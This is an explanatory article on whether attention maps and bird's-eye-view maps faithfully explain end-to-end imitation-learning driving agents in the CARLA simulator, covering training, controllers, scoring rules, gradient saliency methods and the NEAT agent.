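# Attention maps and bird's-eye-view maps as explanations of imitation-learning driving agents in CARLA

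## How these agents drive and what an explanation would have to show

Researchers use attention maps and bird's-eye-view (BEV) maps to explain the behaviour of neural networks that drive cars. An attention map shows how strongly a network weights each part of its input, such as each patch of a camera image. A BEV map shows the scene from above as the network represents it. Much of the work on both uses the CARLA simulator and end-to-end agents, which are networks trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. Such an agent contains millions of learned numbers and no explicit rule like "brake for pedestrians", so nobody can look up why it braked. The maps are meant to help explain such decisions, and judging them requires knowing what the agents learn from and how their outputs control the car.

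### Learning to drive by copying

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) presented CARLA as an open-source layer on top of a game engine. A server computes the physics and renders the streets, and the agent runs as a client that sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. Driving in them was already hard for an agent trained by imitation, which completed 83% of its trips through traffic in the training town and 38% in the test town.

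CARLA suits research on explanations because researchers can compare a network's picture of a scene with the truth. The simulator holds the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, the state of every traffic light and the class of every pixel. Researchers can also fix the random seed, change one thing and run the scene again, which is impossible on a real street. The drawback is limited realism. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, leaves out CARLA's benchmarks because game-engine images and a small set of scripted scenes let an agent overfit to the simulator. An explanation that holds in CARLA may therefore describe behavior that the agent could only have learned in the simulator.

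Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert driver. In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that reads the simulator's true state. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) used a typical one to train the agent of the same name. This expert follows a planned path, aims for 4 m/s on open road and 3 m/s inside intersections, and drops its target speed to zero as soon as it predicts a red-light violation or a collision with another road user. The expert's reason for braking is therefore explicit in its code, but the agent learns to copy only the resulting trajectory.

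The plainest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Its data is a set of $N$ pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, where $o_i$ is what the sensors recorded at one moment and $a_i$ is what the expert did. Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\, a_i\big)$$

where $F$ is the network and $\ell$, the loss, measures how far its action lies from the expert's. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, used the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. Many later agents use absolute differences.

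The training loss does not depend on why the network chooses an action. Suppose the expert stops at a red light while the car ahead stops too. A network that responds to the light and a network that responds to the car can reach the same loss on that frame, and only a scene with one cue but not the other will distinguish them. Relying on the wrong cue is called causal confusion, and the possibility of it makes attention maps and bird's-eye-view maps hard to interpret.

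Codevilla and colleagues addressed a different weakness. The formula assumes that the observation determines the action, but at a junction the same image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither. Their solution, conditional imitation learning, also gives the network a command $c_i$, such as "turn left at the next intersection", and trains $F(o_i, c_i;\theta)$. If the command is just another input, the network's output may not depend on it, so they also built a version in which the command selects one of several output branches.

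Many later agents receive a target point instead of a command. A target point is a location on the route, given in the car's own coordinates. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, note that these points are in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average, so they give the network geometric information that a command does not. With either signal, part of the reason for a turn comes from outside the camera image, so a map drawn over the image cannot show it.

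### From the network's output to steering and speed

*Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2023) sorts end-to-end agents into two families by their output. The first family outputs the controls directly. The paper's own agent is of this kind and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, each between −1 and 1, with negative acceleration meaning braking. The second family outputs waypoints, which are predicted future positions of the agent's own vehicle, and a separate controller turns them into controls.

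The controller is usually a pair of PID controllers, one for speed and one for steering. A PID controller compares a target value with the actual one and corrects according to the size of the error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. For example, suppose the car is at the origin, facing along the positive y-axis, and the network predicts waypoints at (0, 2), (0, 4), (0, 6) and (0, 8), in metres, for moments half a second apart. Successive waypoints are 2 m apart, so the target speed is 4 m/s, and if the car is doing 6 m/s, the speed controller slows it down. The waypoints are straight ahead, so the steering controller keeps the wheel straight. If the first waypoint were at (0.5, 2) instead, it would be about 14 degrees to the car's right, and the controller would steer right.

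This scheme has no separate output for braking, so the spacing of the waypoints conveys the speed. Waypoints half a metre apart mean 1 m/s, and waypoints all on one spot mean a standstill. Jaeger and colleagues point out that waypoints on one spot no longer define a direction, so the controller needs an extra rule to steer at all. They object more generally that waypoints combine the path with the speed, and they propose predicting a path at fixed distances and a separate target speed. The same problem affects explanations, because a picture that explains the waypoints does not separate the reason for turning from the reason for slowing down.

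The controller can also move the car independently of the network's output, and no visualization of the network's internals can explain those movements. Chitta and colleagues found that cloned agents can stop and never start again, because a stationary car in the training data mostly stays stationary. Their controller therefore drives the car forward at 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds after 55 seconds without movement, unless the lidar (a laser range sensor) detects something just in front.

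### Scoring the driving

Several kinds of evidence about the pictures depend on whether an agent drives better or worse after some change, as measured by three scores. Route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the agent covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The driving score is the product of these two for each route, averaged over all routes.

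The infraction score $P$ falls as infractions accumulate, by a formula that depends on the version of the CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public competition. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the score as a product, $P = \prod_j p_j^{n_j}$, where $n_j$ counts the infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that type. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces this with $P = 1/(1+\sum_j c_j n_j)$, where $c_j$ is the penalty coefficient for type $j$.

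| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ (version 1.0) | Coefficient $c_j$ (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

An agent covers 80% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light. Under the old rule, its infraction score is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and its driving score is 33.6. Under the new rule, its infraction score is 1/2.1, about 0.48, and its driving score is 38.1.

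The organisers changed the rule in March 2025 because, according to the CARLA Leaderboard, entrants had worked out that they could score higher by stopping early. For example, if an agent hits one car in every fifth of the route, the old formula, which multiplied penalties, gives it a driving score of 12 after the first fifth and 14.4 after the second, but only 7.8 at the finish. The agent therefore scores highest by stopping 40% of the way along the route. Under the new formula, its score rises throughout, from 11.8 after the first fifth to 22.2 at the finish.

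Success rate is the share of routes that an agent completes successfully, but studies have defined success differently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted any trip that reached its goal in time, even if the car had collided with something. Xiao and colleagues used a benchmark in which a collision ends the trip as a failure. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 m with one dangerous situation each, is the strictest of the three. It counts a route only if the driving score is 100%, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024).

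Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published Bench2Drive results for 15 agents. The driving scores range from about 42 to 89, and the best success rates are around 70%. On the longer routes of the longest6 v2 benchmark, however, *CLEAR* (2026) reports a success rate of zero for all earlier methods, including large-scale imitation, and improves on it by adding reinforcement learning (training by reward for what the agent does in the simulator).

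Small differences in driving score are weak evidence that one agent drives better than another. Jaeger and colleagues trained each variant of their agent three times and tested every copy three times, and the standard deviation across training runs still reached 9 points on average scores of around 40. A three-point gain after retraining an agent with a different attention mechanism therefore shows very little unless it is based on many runs.

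All these scores come from closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions move the car and so determine what its sensors record next. An open-loop test replays recorded driving and measures how close the agent's output comes to the expert's in each frame. Open-loop tests take little compute and are exactly repeatable, but they put the agent only in situations that the expert got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) gives the standard argument for why this matters. A small error moves the car slightly off the expert's line, into situations that the training data covers less well, where the agent is more likely to err again. If the agent errs at rate $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's own states, the only general guarantee is that its added loss over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^2\epsilon$. For one minute of driving at 20 decisions a second, $T$ is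 1,200.

The limited data available support this argument. In a small sample of seven agents, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between open-loop distance from the expert's path and closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD, which chains perception, prediction and planning in one network, had the smallest distance of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. An open-loop score built from collisions, road-keeping and progress correlated much more strongly with driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight agents. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a reason besides compounding errors why closeness to the expert predicts driving score so poorly. Measuring closeness penalises valid alternatives, so an agent that passes an obstacle on the other side from the expert scores badly even when its plan is good.

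Closed-loop scores can also mislead. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the steering implied by the agent's waypoints and steers towards the target point instead, in some scenarios on more than half of all frames. With this substitution turned off, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of a similar agent, VAD, barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy agent that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target point scored 48.57. Much of UniAD's original score therefore came from the controller, and an explanation of UniAD's waypoints would not have explained the car's steering on frames where the controller discarded them.

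### What an attention map displays

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, a common type of neural network, mixes information from different parts of its input. The input arrives as a list of elements. In a driving agent these may be patches of a camera image, cells of a grid on the ground, or whole objects such as cars. From each element the network computes a key, a vector used for matching, and a value, a vector holding the information to pass along. Whatever gathers the information has a query vector. The dot product of the query with the key of element $j$, divided by the square root of the vectors' length to keep the numbers moderate, gives a score $s_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

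$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An attention map is a drawing of them.

If three elements have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Drawn over an image, the first element is bright and the second is dim. If the elements' values are the single numbers 0.1, 3.0 and 0, the first element contributes 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.07, to the output, and the second contributes 0.24 × 3.0, or about 0.73. The dim element contributes more than ten times as much as the bright one, but the map doesn't show this because it leaves out the values.

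The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs in trained networks. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point for language models by rewriting attention as a sum of weighted vectors, in which each vector's length matters as much as its weight. It found that frequent words often get high weights but have short vectors. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) restates this finding and builds on it. Direction also matters, because a vector that points away from the output counteracts it. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore measures an element's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its value vector and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. All of this evidence comes from text. The algebra is the same in a driving agent, but we would have to measure how far weights and contributions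 diverge there.

A real agent also has many attention maps. It has several layers, and each typically runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, so a single published map is either one chosen from many or an average. Attention is also seldom the only path through the network. TransFuser adds each attention block's output to its input features and later averages over all patches, so a patch with an attention weight of zero everywhere would still have some influence on the waypoints.

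### What a bird's-eye-view map displays

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) semantic map is a top-down grid around the vehicle in which each cell has a class. *NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) uses five classes (none, road, obstacle, red light and green light) and covers 50 m ahead of the car and 25 m to either side. A traffic light occupies hardly any ground, so *NEAT* assigns the light's class to every point within a fixed radius of its pole. A red blob on the map is therefore a convention for displaying a signal and is much larger than the light itself.

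A driving plan is easier to check from above because it is a set of places on the ground. In a camera image, a car 40 m away looks a quarter as wide as the same car at 10 m, and two metres of road may fill a third of the picture or a few rows of pixels. Loukkal, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020) argue in *Driving among Flatmobiles* that this uneven scale makes the camera view ill suited to forecasting motion. On a grid with half-metre cells, two waypoints 2 m apart are always four cells apart. Chitta and colleagues also observe that objects do not hide one another from above. A reader can lay the waypoints over the map and see whether they run through a parked van.

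A driving agent can take the bird's-eye-view map as input or predict it as output. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it as input, giving the network a stack of six top-down images that show the desired route, the drivable area, the lane boundaries and the traffic lights at three moments. Agents that drive from cameras more often predict the map as an auxiliary task, an extra output trained alongside the driving with labels from the simulator. The network then computes both the map and the waypoints from shared features. Training on the map may well improve those features, but it doesn't guarantee that the planning branch uses the information shown in the map.

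### What would count as showing a cause

If an agent slows down when a pedestrian is at the kerb, the claim that it slowed because of the pedestrian can be divided into three questions.

1. Does the network represent the pedestrian at all?
2. Does that information reach the part of the network that produces the waypoints or controls?
3. Does it change the action?

A BEV map with an obstacle in the right cell is good evidence on the first question but little evidence on the other two. An attention map helps with the second, within the limits of the arithmetic above. A high weight shows that information could pass through, but not how much did. The third question requires an intervention, such as deleting the pedestrian, keeping the rest of the scene fixed and comparing the two plans. If the plans differ, that settles all three questions for that scene, since information that the network lacked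 or never passed on could not have changed the plan. But a network can also have information without using it to plan. While probing UniAD, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that it solves perception and prediction well but that its planning part makes little use of the results. An accurate map of the scene from such an agent is therefore misleading as evidence of what influenced the plan.

"The action" also needs a precise definition. Deleting an object from one recorded frame shows whether the planned waypoints depend on it at that moment. Whether the car would have driven differently has to be tested in closed loop, because that depends on the controller and on everything that happens afterwards. A ten-centimetre shift in a waypoint may have no effect after passing through the controller, or it may start a drift out of the lane.

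An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person thinks should matter, and faithful if it matches what changes the agent's output. An attention map that highlights a red traffic light is plausible, but it is not faithful if the agent stops only because the car ahead has stopped and would run the same light on an empty road. A map can also be faithful but implausible. One that highlights a stretch of blank wall looks like a malfunction, but it is the better explanation if the agent uses the wall to steer.

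Of the two, plausibility is much easier to test. A person can look at the map, or a program can compare it with CARLA's record of where the pedestrians and traffic lights are. The map could also be compared with what made the expert brake, since the expert is a program and this can be read from it directly. That comparison would still test only plausibility, because the agent learned to copy the expert's actions and may arrive at them in a different way.

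## Inspecting attention maps drawn over the camera image

Researchers usually present attention maps as a few example frames with the weights drawn over the camera image. These examples can show only that the maps are plausible. Papers often also compare how well the agent drives with and without its attention mechanism, but this comparison provides little evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

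### One weight for each of 48 regions

Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, designed a CARLA agent so that its attention would be easy to draw. Five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over a front-camera image 600 pixels wide and 264 high, turn it into a grid of features that keeps the layout of the scene. The agent lays 48 fixed rectangular regions over this grid: 2 that cover the left and right halves, 6 full-width strips, 8 boxes a quarter of the image in size and 32 boxes of 150 by 132 pixels. A pooling step divides each region into 4 × 4 cells and keeps the largest value of each of the 64 features in each cell. Every region $i$, whatever its shape, becomes a vector $r_i$ of 1,024 numbers.

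A linear layer takes all 48 vectors together and gives each region a score. As in a transformer, a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and the weighted sum $r_a = \sum_i \alpha_i r_i$ goes to the layers that compute the steering angle. But this agent has only one set of weights per frame, and the steering layers get nothing from the image except $r_a$. A region with a weight of zero can still affect the steering, because its features enter the linear layer and can change other regions' weights.

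The agent has a separate attention layer for each of four commands, so one frame yields four maps. In the published examples, the attention weight for "turn right" fell on the right of the image, usually low, and the weight for "turn left" fell on the left, usually higher up. Cultrera and colleagues attribute the difference in height to the manoeuvre, since a right turn follows the pavement round the corner while a left turn crosses the road. When no junction was in view, the weight stayed on the road and spread out until a possible turning appeared. For "go straight" the weight fell on both sides of the road, and for "follow the lane" it fell on the road ahead.

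In the most interesting example, the car reached a T-junction under the command "follow the lane". The command has no clear meaning there, and neither the training data nor the benchmark includes this case. The attention weight no longer fell only on the road ahead, and the car turned one way or the other without leaving the road. The map is equally compatible with two explanations. The network may have detected the end of the road and searched for a way out, or the steering output may have tipped to one side for some other reason while the weights changed alongside it.

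These maps relate only to steering, because the network outputs only a steering angle. Cultrera and colleagues held the throttle constant in training and testing, for an average speed of about 10 km/h. The agent has no means of stopping, so a bright patch over a red light can't be read as a reason for stopping. Cultrera and colleagues also suggest that attention helps the agent take other vehicles into account, but the agent could respond to those vehicles only by steering.

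The maps are also coarse. The smallest box covers an eighth of the image, which is enough to hold a car, the kerb beside it and the lane marking in front of it. These small boxes are 30 pixels apart, so neighbours share about four-fifths of their area. If the drawing adds up overlapping boxes, a small bright spot may only be where several large boxes cross. When Cultrera and colleagues retrained the agent without the small boxes, average success fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 7 points without the quarter-image boxes. They kept the small boxes partly because the map would be much coarser without them, so some of the map's detail comes from boxes that contribute little to the driving.

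### Letting the network place the regions

One remedy for a coarse grid is to let the network choose its own boxes. *Explaining autonomous driving with visual attention and end-to-end trainable region proposals* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) tests two ways of doing this. A region proposal network shifts and resizes preset boxes according to the image features near each one. A spatial transformer network computes a position and a scale for each box from the whole image. Both learned only from the error in the steering angle, without labelled boxes. With about 100 boxes each, the spatial transformer averaged 85% success and the region proposal network 76%. The fixed grid had averaged 84%.

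Cultrera and colleagues also added up the five most heavily weighted boxes for each command over a validation set of 74,000 frames. With the spatial transformer, the weight for "follow the lane" lay on the horizon and the pavements, and the weight for "go straight" lay on the centre line. For turns, the weight had two peaks, one on the nearby centre line and one further ahead on the side of the turn. With the region proposal network, most of the boxes lay on the left and right edges of the road at the horizon.

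With the fixed grid, the right side of the road had the higher weight under all four commands. In the 2020 examples, however, the weight for "turn left" fell on the left. These results can both be true, since a single frame at the entrance to a junction may look different from an average over thousands of frames. But someone who saw only the 2020 examples would get a simpler picture of the agent than the full set supports.

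The agents using the fixed grid and the spatial transformer also drive about equally well, although their attention weights fall on different parts of the scene. Each map may accurately represent its own agent, but we can't judge from driving skill which places a correct map should highlight.

### Maps computed from gradients

An attention mechanism is part of the network from the start of training, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out, whereas a saliency map comes from an analysis of a network that has already learned to drive. Most such analyses use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if some number inside the network changed very slightly. A popular method, Grad-CAM, works on the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer. For an output $y$ and a layer with $Z$ cells per map, it computes

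$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $w_k$ is large if strengthening feature $k$ would raise the output, and the map $M$ is bright where such features are active. The maximum discards everything that would lower the output. This makes sense for explaining why a classifier labeled an image "dog", which was the original use, but less sense for steering, where negative values mean a turn in the other direction.

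*Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2021) used Grad-CAM on an agent that outputs steering, throttle and brake from a single camera. The agent also learns to predict three other things: the class of every pixel, its distance, and the state of the traffic light. Attention modules strengthen certain features and positions for each task. The published pictures are Grad-CAM maps summed over the three controls, and don't show the values inside these modules. Because of the summing, a car highlighted ahead may have influenced the brake, the steering or both. On randomly picked frames, the maps of all the agents tested highlighted features such as the centre line and the edge of the pavement. The maps of the agent with attention were narrower, often limited to the middle of the road or the vehicle in front.

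In the maps for the traffic-light output, agents without the attention modules showed a bright area over the whole signal and its pole when the light was red. The agent with the modules showed a tighter bright area that, strangely, left out the red lamp itself. The map may be too coarse to place a few pixels correctly, or the network may recognise the state of the light from something around the lamp, but the map alone isn't enough to tell which. Even a perfect map wouldn't explain the braking, because the driving branch receives image features, speed and the command, but not the predicted state of the light.

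Xiao and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to outputs that can be positive or negative. If the output is negative, as in braking, their method uses the negative gradients, and otherwise the positive ones. Their agent, CIL++, has three cameras that together cover 180 degrees. A convolutional network turns each image into a 10 × 10 grid of feature vectors, and the agent adds its speed and the command to all 300 of them. A transformer with four layers of four heads mixes the vectors, and a final stage averages them and computes the controls. Each head has 300 × 300 attention weights, which makes 1.44 million per frame. The published map shows none of these weights because it comes from the last convolutional layer, before the transformer, although the gradients pass back through the transformer to reach that layer.

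The paper's example is a junction where pedestrians are crossing. The agent brakes hard (0.794 out of 1) despite a green light and a command to turn left. The attention map is bright in three areas: the pedestrians, the traffic light and the edge of the lane. Xiao and colleagues see a clear causal link from the pedestrians to the braking. They may well be right, but the map doesn't single out the pedestrians, since the green light is bright too. Readers attribute the braking to the pedestrians because they already know that drivers stop for pedestrians and not for green lights.

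Integrated Gradients, another common method, compares the actual image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It assigns to pixel $i$ the value

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

These values add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. A steering map of this kind therefore explains why the steering angle differs from the one the network would give for a black image, which people seldom want to know.

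In their 2023 study, Cultrera and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and two related methods to their agent without attention. The maps were sparse and lay mostly on the road surface, with no pattern that suggested a reason for a manoeuvre. The researchers concluded that built-in attention explains decisions better. But they compared maps from different networks and judged them by how much sense they made to a person. The agent without attention may steer by scattered patches of road surface, in which case a sparse, uninformative map would be accurate.

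### Why better driving does not validate the map

In all three projects, removing attention made the agent worse on most tests.

| Agent | Measure | With attention | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid (2020) | Average success over all tests | 84% | 69% |
| Fixed grid (2020) | Success at navigation, new town | 53% | 25% |
| Multi-task agent (2021) | Success at navigation in traffic, new town | 91% | 82% |
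| Multi-task agent (2021) | Red lights crossed, same test | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Multi-task agent (2021) | Red lights crossed, dense traffic, training town | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| CIL++ (2023) | Success in busy traffic, new town | 88% | 70% |

Some of these gains are too large to dismiss as noise, but the traffic-light figures are less reliable. Ishihara and colleagues' agent ran fewer red lights with attention than without it in all four tasks of one benchmark in the new town. On a second benchmark the results were mixed, and the 10.7% in the table has a standard deviation of 19.1 points over three training runs. Ishihara and colleagues suspect that strong low sunlight and crowded streets caused the erratic results.

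A larger problem is that the versions without attention differ in other ways. The 2020 baseline processes the whole image instead of 48 pooled regions, so the gain may come partly from the pooling. For CIL++, Xiao and colleagues replaced the transformer with averaging of each camera's features over the whole image, which discards where things are. They attribute the drop to a 70% success rate to this loss. Their variant that kept the transformer but fed it the averaged features supports this explanation, because its success rate was 64%, lower than that of the version without attention.

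Even in a perfectly controlled comparison, a gain would show only that the attention mechanism helps the network, and it can help without its weights measuring importance. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* with a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network could attend only to the first five words of a review and to four dummy tokens, A to D, which were the same in every review and so carried no information. After training, it put 68% of its attention on A for positive reviews and 93% on B, C and D for negative ones. The attention layer had already classified the review from its full text, and the dummy tokens it weighted passed that classification to the next layers. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. A map of those weights would highlight the meaningless dummy tokens even though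 the network classifies well.

Something similar may happen in the fixed-grid driving agent. The sum $r_a$ doesn't record which region each part came from, so the steering layers can get the positions of objects only from the coarse layout inside each region and the pattern of weights. Cultrera and colleagues tested a version that scored each region independently, using only its content. Success fell from 97% to 47% on routes with one turn and from 91% to 45% on navigation, but stayed at 100% on driving straight. They attribute the drop to the network's need to relate what it detects to its position in the image. If so, the weights help to convey position and don't measure importance alone. The kerb could be bright because it matters, or because the attention layer signals a right turn by weighting it.

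This argument depends on the 2020 description of the design. The 2023 paper gives identical success rates for the fixed grid but describes the weighted vectors as joined end to end, which would preserve their order. Shuffling the boxes in that version cut navigation success from 91% to 8%. Under either description, the agent relies heavily on position, and a map drawn from the weights doesn't show how it uses position.

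To prevent this, Bai and colleagues first train the later layers with random attention weights, so that those layers can't learn a code, then freeze them and train only the attention layer. None of the driving agents above was trained this way.

### The choice of examples

Even a faithful map of one frame may not be representative of the agent. The 2023 CIL++ paper shows a readable map for a single scene, at a junction. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024), which adds an attention loss to the same agent, reported that attempts to interpret the agent's actions through activation maps had been unsuccessful, and that the maps were far from readable even when it drove perfectly. Readers of the 2023 paper had no way to know that the junction scene was unusual.

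The same habit is common in research on game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

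Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about the game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps are bright around a gap in the wall, and people had concluded that the agent aims at such tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the gap moved but the bright area didn't move with it. The tunnel explanation was therefore wrong, at least as a general rule, even though the original map was a real output of the agent. These agents learned by reinforcement rather than by imitation, but people could misinterpret a driving agent's maps in the same way.

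Scaling can also mislead. If each map is scaled to its own brightest value, a nearly even spread of weights looks as decisive as a sharp peak. With 48 regions, an even spread gives each about 0.02, so a highest weight of 0.03 in one map would appear as bright as a highest weight of 0.9 in another. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), a paper on end-to-end driving, normalises each attention map separately, and states in a caption that the selected cases show spatial reading patterns "rather than causal contributions". *TuringPAI* (2026) analyses two scenes with Integrated Gradients, where one version of a driving model has an extra bright area around a road user, and says only that this may indicate an additional cue. Inspecting a few examples is still normal practice, but some researchers now draw weaker conclusions from it.

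### Using maps to find faults

The best reply to these objections is that a map can be useful without proving anything. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend saliency maps as a tool for exploration. A researcher can use a map to form a hypothesis and then test it with an experiment.

Cultrera and colleagues infer from their 2023 heatmaps that their agent uses gaps in the centre line as a cue for turning, since CARLA's centre lines often stop at junctions. If so, the agent has learned a shortcut that would fail wherever the line continues. The heatmaps can't confirm this, but painting a line across a few junctions in the simulator would. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* describes a similar test for VisualBackProp, a quick method for marking influential pixels. Shifting only the marked regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving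 Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) builds a check into the map by deleting bright areas that don't affect the output.

Attention maps can also help find bad drives automatically. Cultrera and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their agent's attention maps. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, and it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. They then ranked 600 test drives, half of them failures, by the largest rebuilding error in each. The area under the precision-recall curve was 71.5, against 50.1 for an autoencoder trained on the camera images. Random ranking would give about 50, so the maps were somewhat useful and the images were not. Average precision, a related measure, was lower, at 56.2 for the maps and 38.0 for the images. This method works as long as the maps look unusual when the agent is in trouble, even if the bright areas don't cause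 its actions.

A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the system will do. The closest such test in driving scenes used saliency maps for an object detector rather than a driving agent. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, asked 68 people to predict which vehicles a detector would find and whether covering part of a vehicle would change its output. Between two rounds of questions, everyone studied examples of the detector's hits and mistakes, and one group also saw saliency maps. People got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, but the group with maps improved no more than the other. Eye tracking suggested that the maps added no new information because people already looked at the features the detector used. Maps might help more with steering,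 since it is less obvious which parts of a scene should determine the steering angle.

Explanations based on named concepts, rather than attention maps, have changed what people believe about a real self-driving car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) made a planner choose its path through a layer of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and showed their probabilities to the safety driver. When the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, the driver blamed the cone, but the display indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. In a follow-up with 120 people online, those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken beliefs than those who saw generic explanations (3.37 against 5.46 on the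 rating scale). An attention map with a bright patch on the cone would have confirmed the driver's wrong explanation.

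## Measuring whether attention falls on the right object: the NEAT agent

Researchers can count how often an attention map highlights the right object, rather than showing a few chosen frames. Chitta and colleagues did this for NEAT, their 2021 agent that predicts a bird's-eye-view map together with its waypoints. In about 80% of scenes, the image patch with the highest attention weight contained the class that NEAT predicted for a given spot on the ground. But this count covers only the attention weights NEAT uses to classify a spot, not the different ones it uses to plan its path.

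### How NEAT computes its attention

*Supplementary Material for NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) describes a car with three cameras, one facing forward and one turned 60 degrees to each side. NEAT crops each picture to 256 × 256 pixels, and a convolutional network turns the crop into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors. Each vector therefore corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, and the three pictures together give 192 vectors. The agent adds its speed and a code for position to these vectors. A two-layer transformer then mixes information among all 192 and produces a table $c$ with one row per patch.

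The rest of the network answers queries about this table. A query $p = (x, y, t, x', y')$ consists of a place on the ground $(x, y)$, a time $t$ and the target point $(x', y')$. For each query, NEAT computes

$$a_i = a_\phi(p, c_{i-1}), \qquad c_i = \mathrm{softmax}(a_i)^\top c, \qquad (s_i, o_i) = d_\psi(p, c_i)$$

The small network $a_\phi$, the "neural attention field" in the agent's name, scores each of the 192 patches, and $c_i$ is the resulting weighted average of the patch vectors. The decoder $d_\psi$ then outputs $s_i$, a probability for each of the map's five classes, from "none" to "green light", and $o_i$, the offset from $(x, y)$ to where the car should be at time $t$. NEAT does this twice, starting from $c_0$, the unweighted average of all 192 vectors.

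Suppose a cyclist is 12 m ahead of the car and 3 m to the right, and the query is for that spot now.

1. The attention field receives the query and $c_0$, a rough summary of the whole scene. It scores the patches, having learned in training roughly where a spot 12 m ahead and 3 m to the right appears in the pictures.
2. The weighted average $c_1$ now consists mostly of features from that part of the image.
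3. The attention field scores the patches again with $c_1$ in place of $c_0$, so the features from the first round can change where the weight goes. This gives $c_2$.
4. The decoder combines the query with $c_2$ and gives "obstacle" the highest probability. It also outputs an offset.

In one published example of such a query, the final attention weights fall on the part of the image that shows the cyclist.

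These maps are easier to interpret than most. NEAT has only 192 attention weights per query and round, far fewer than CIL++ has per frame. The decoder's only input from the cameras is $c_2$. Geiger (2021) also points out in the lecture slides *Driving with Attention* that the encoder, which produces $c$, doesn't receive the query or the target point. All queries on a frame therefore use the same 192 vectors, and their maps differ only in the weights.

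### What the 80% measures

Chitta and colleagues picked one random location in each validation scene, found the patch with the largest final attention weight, and checked whether that patch contained the class NEAT had predicted for the location. It did in 79.67% of scenes.

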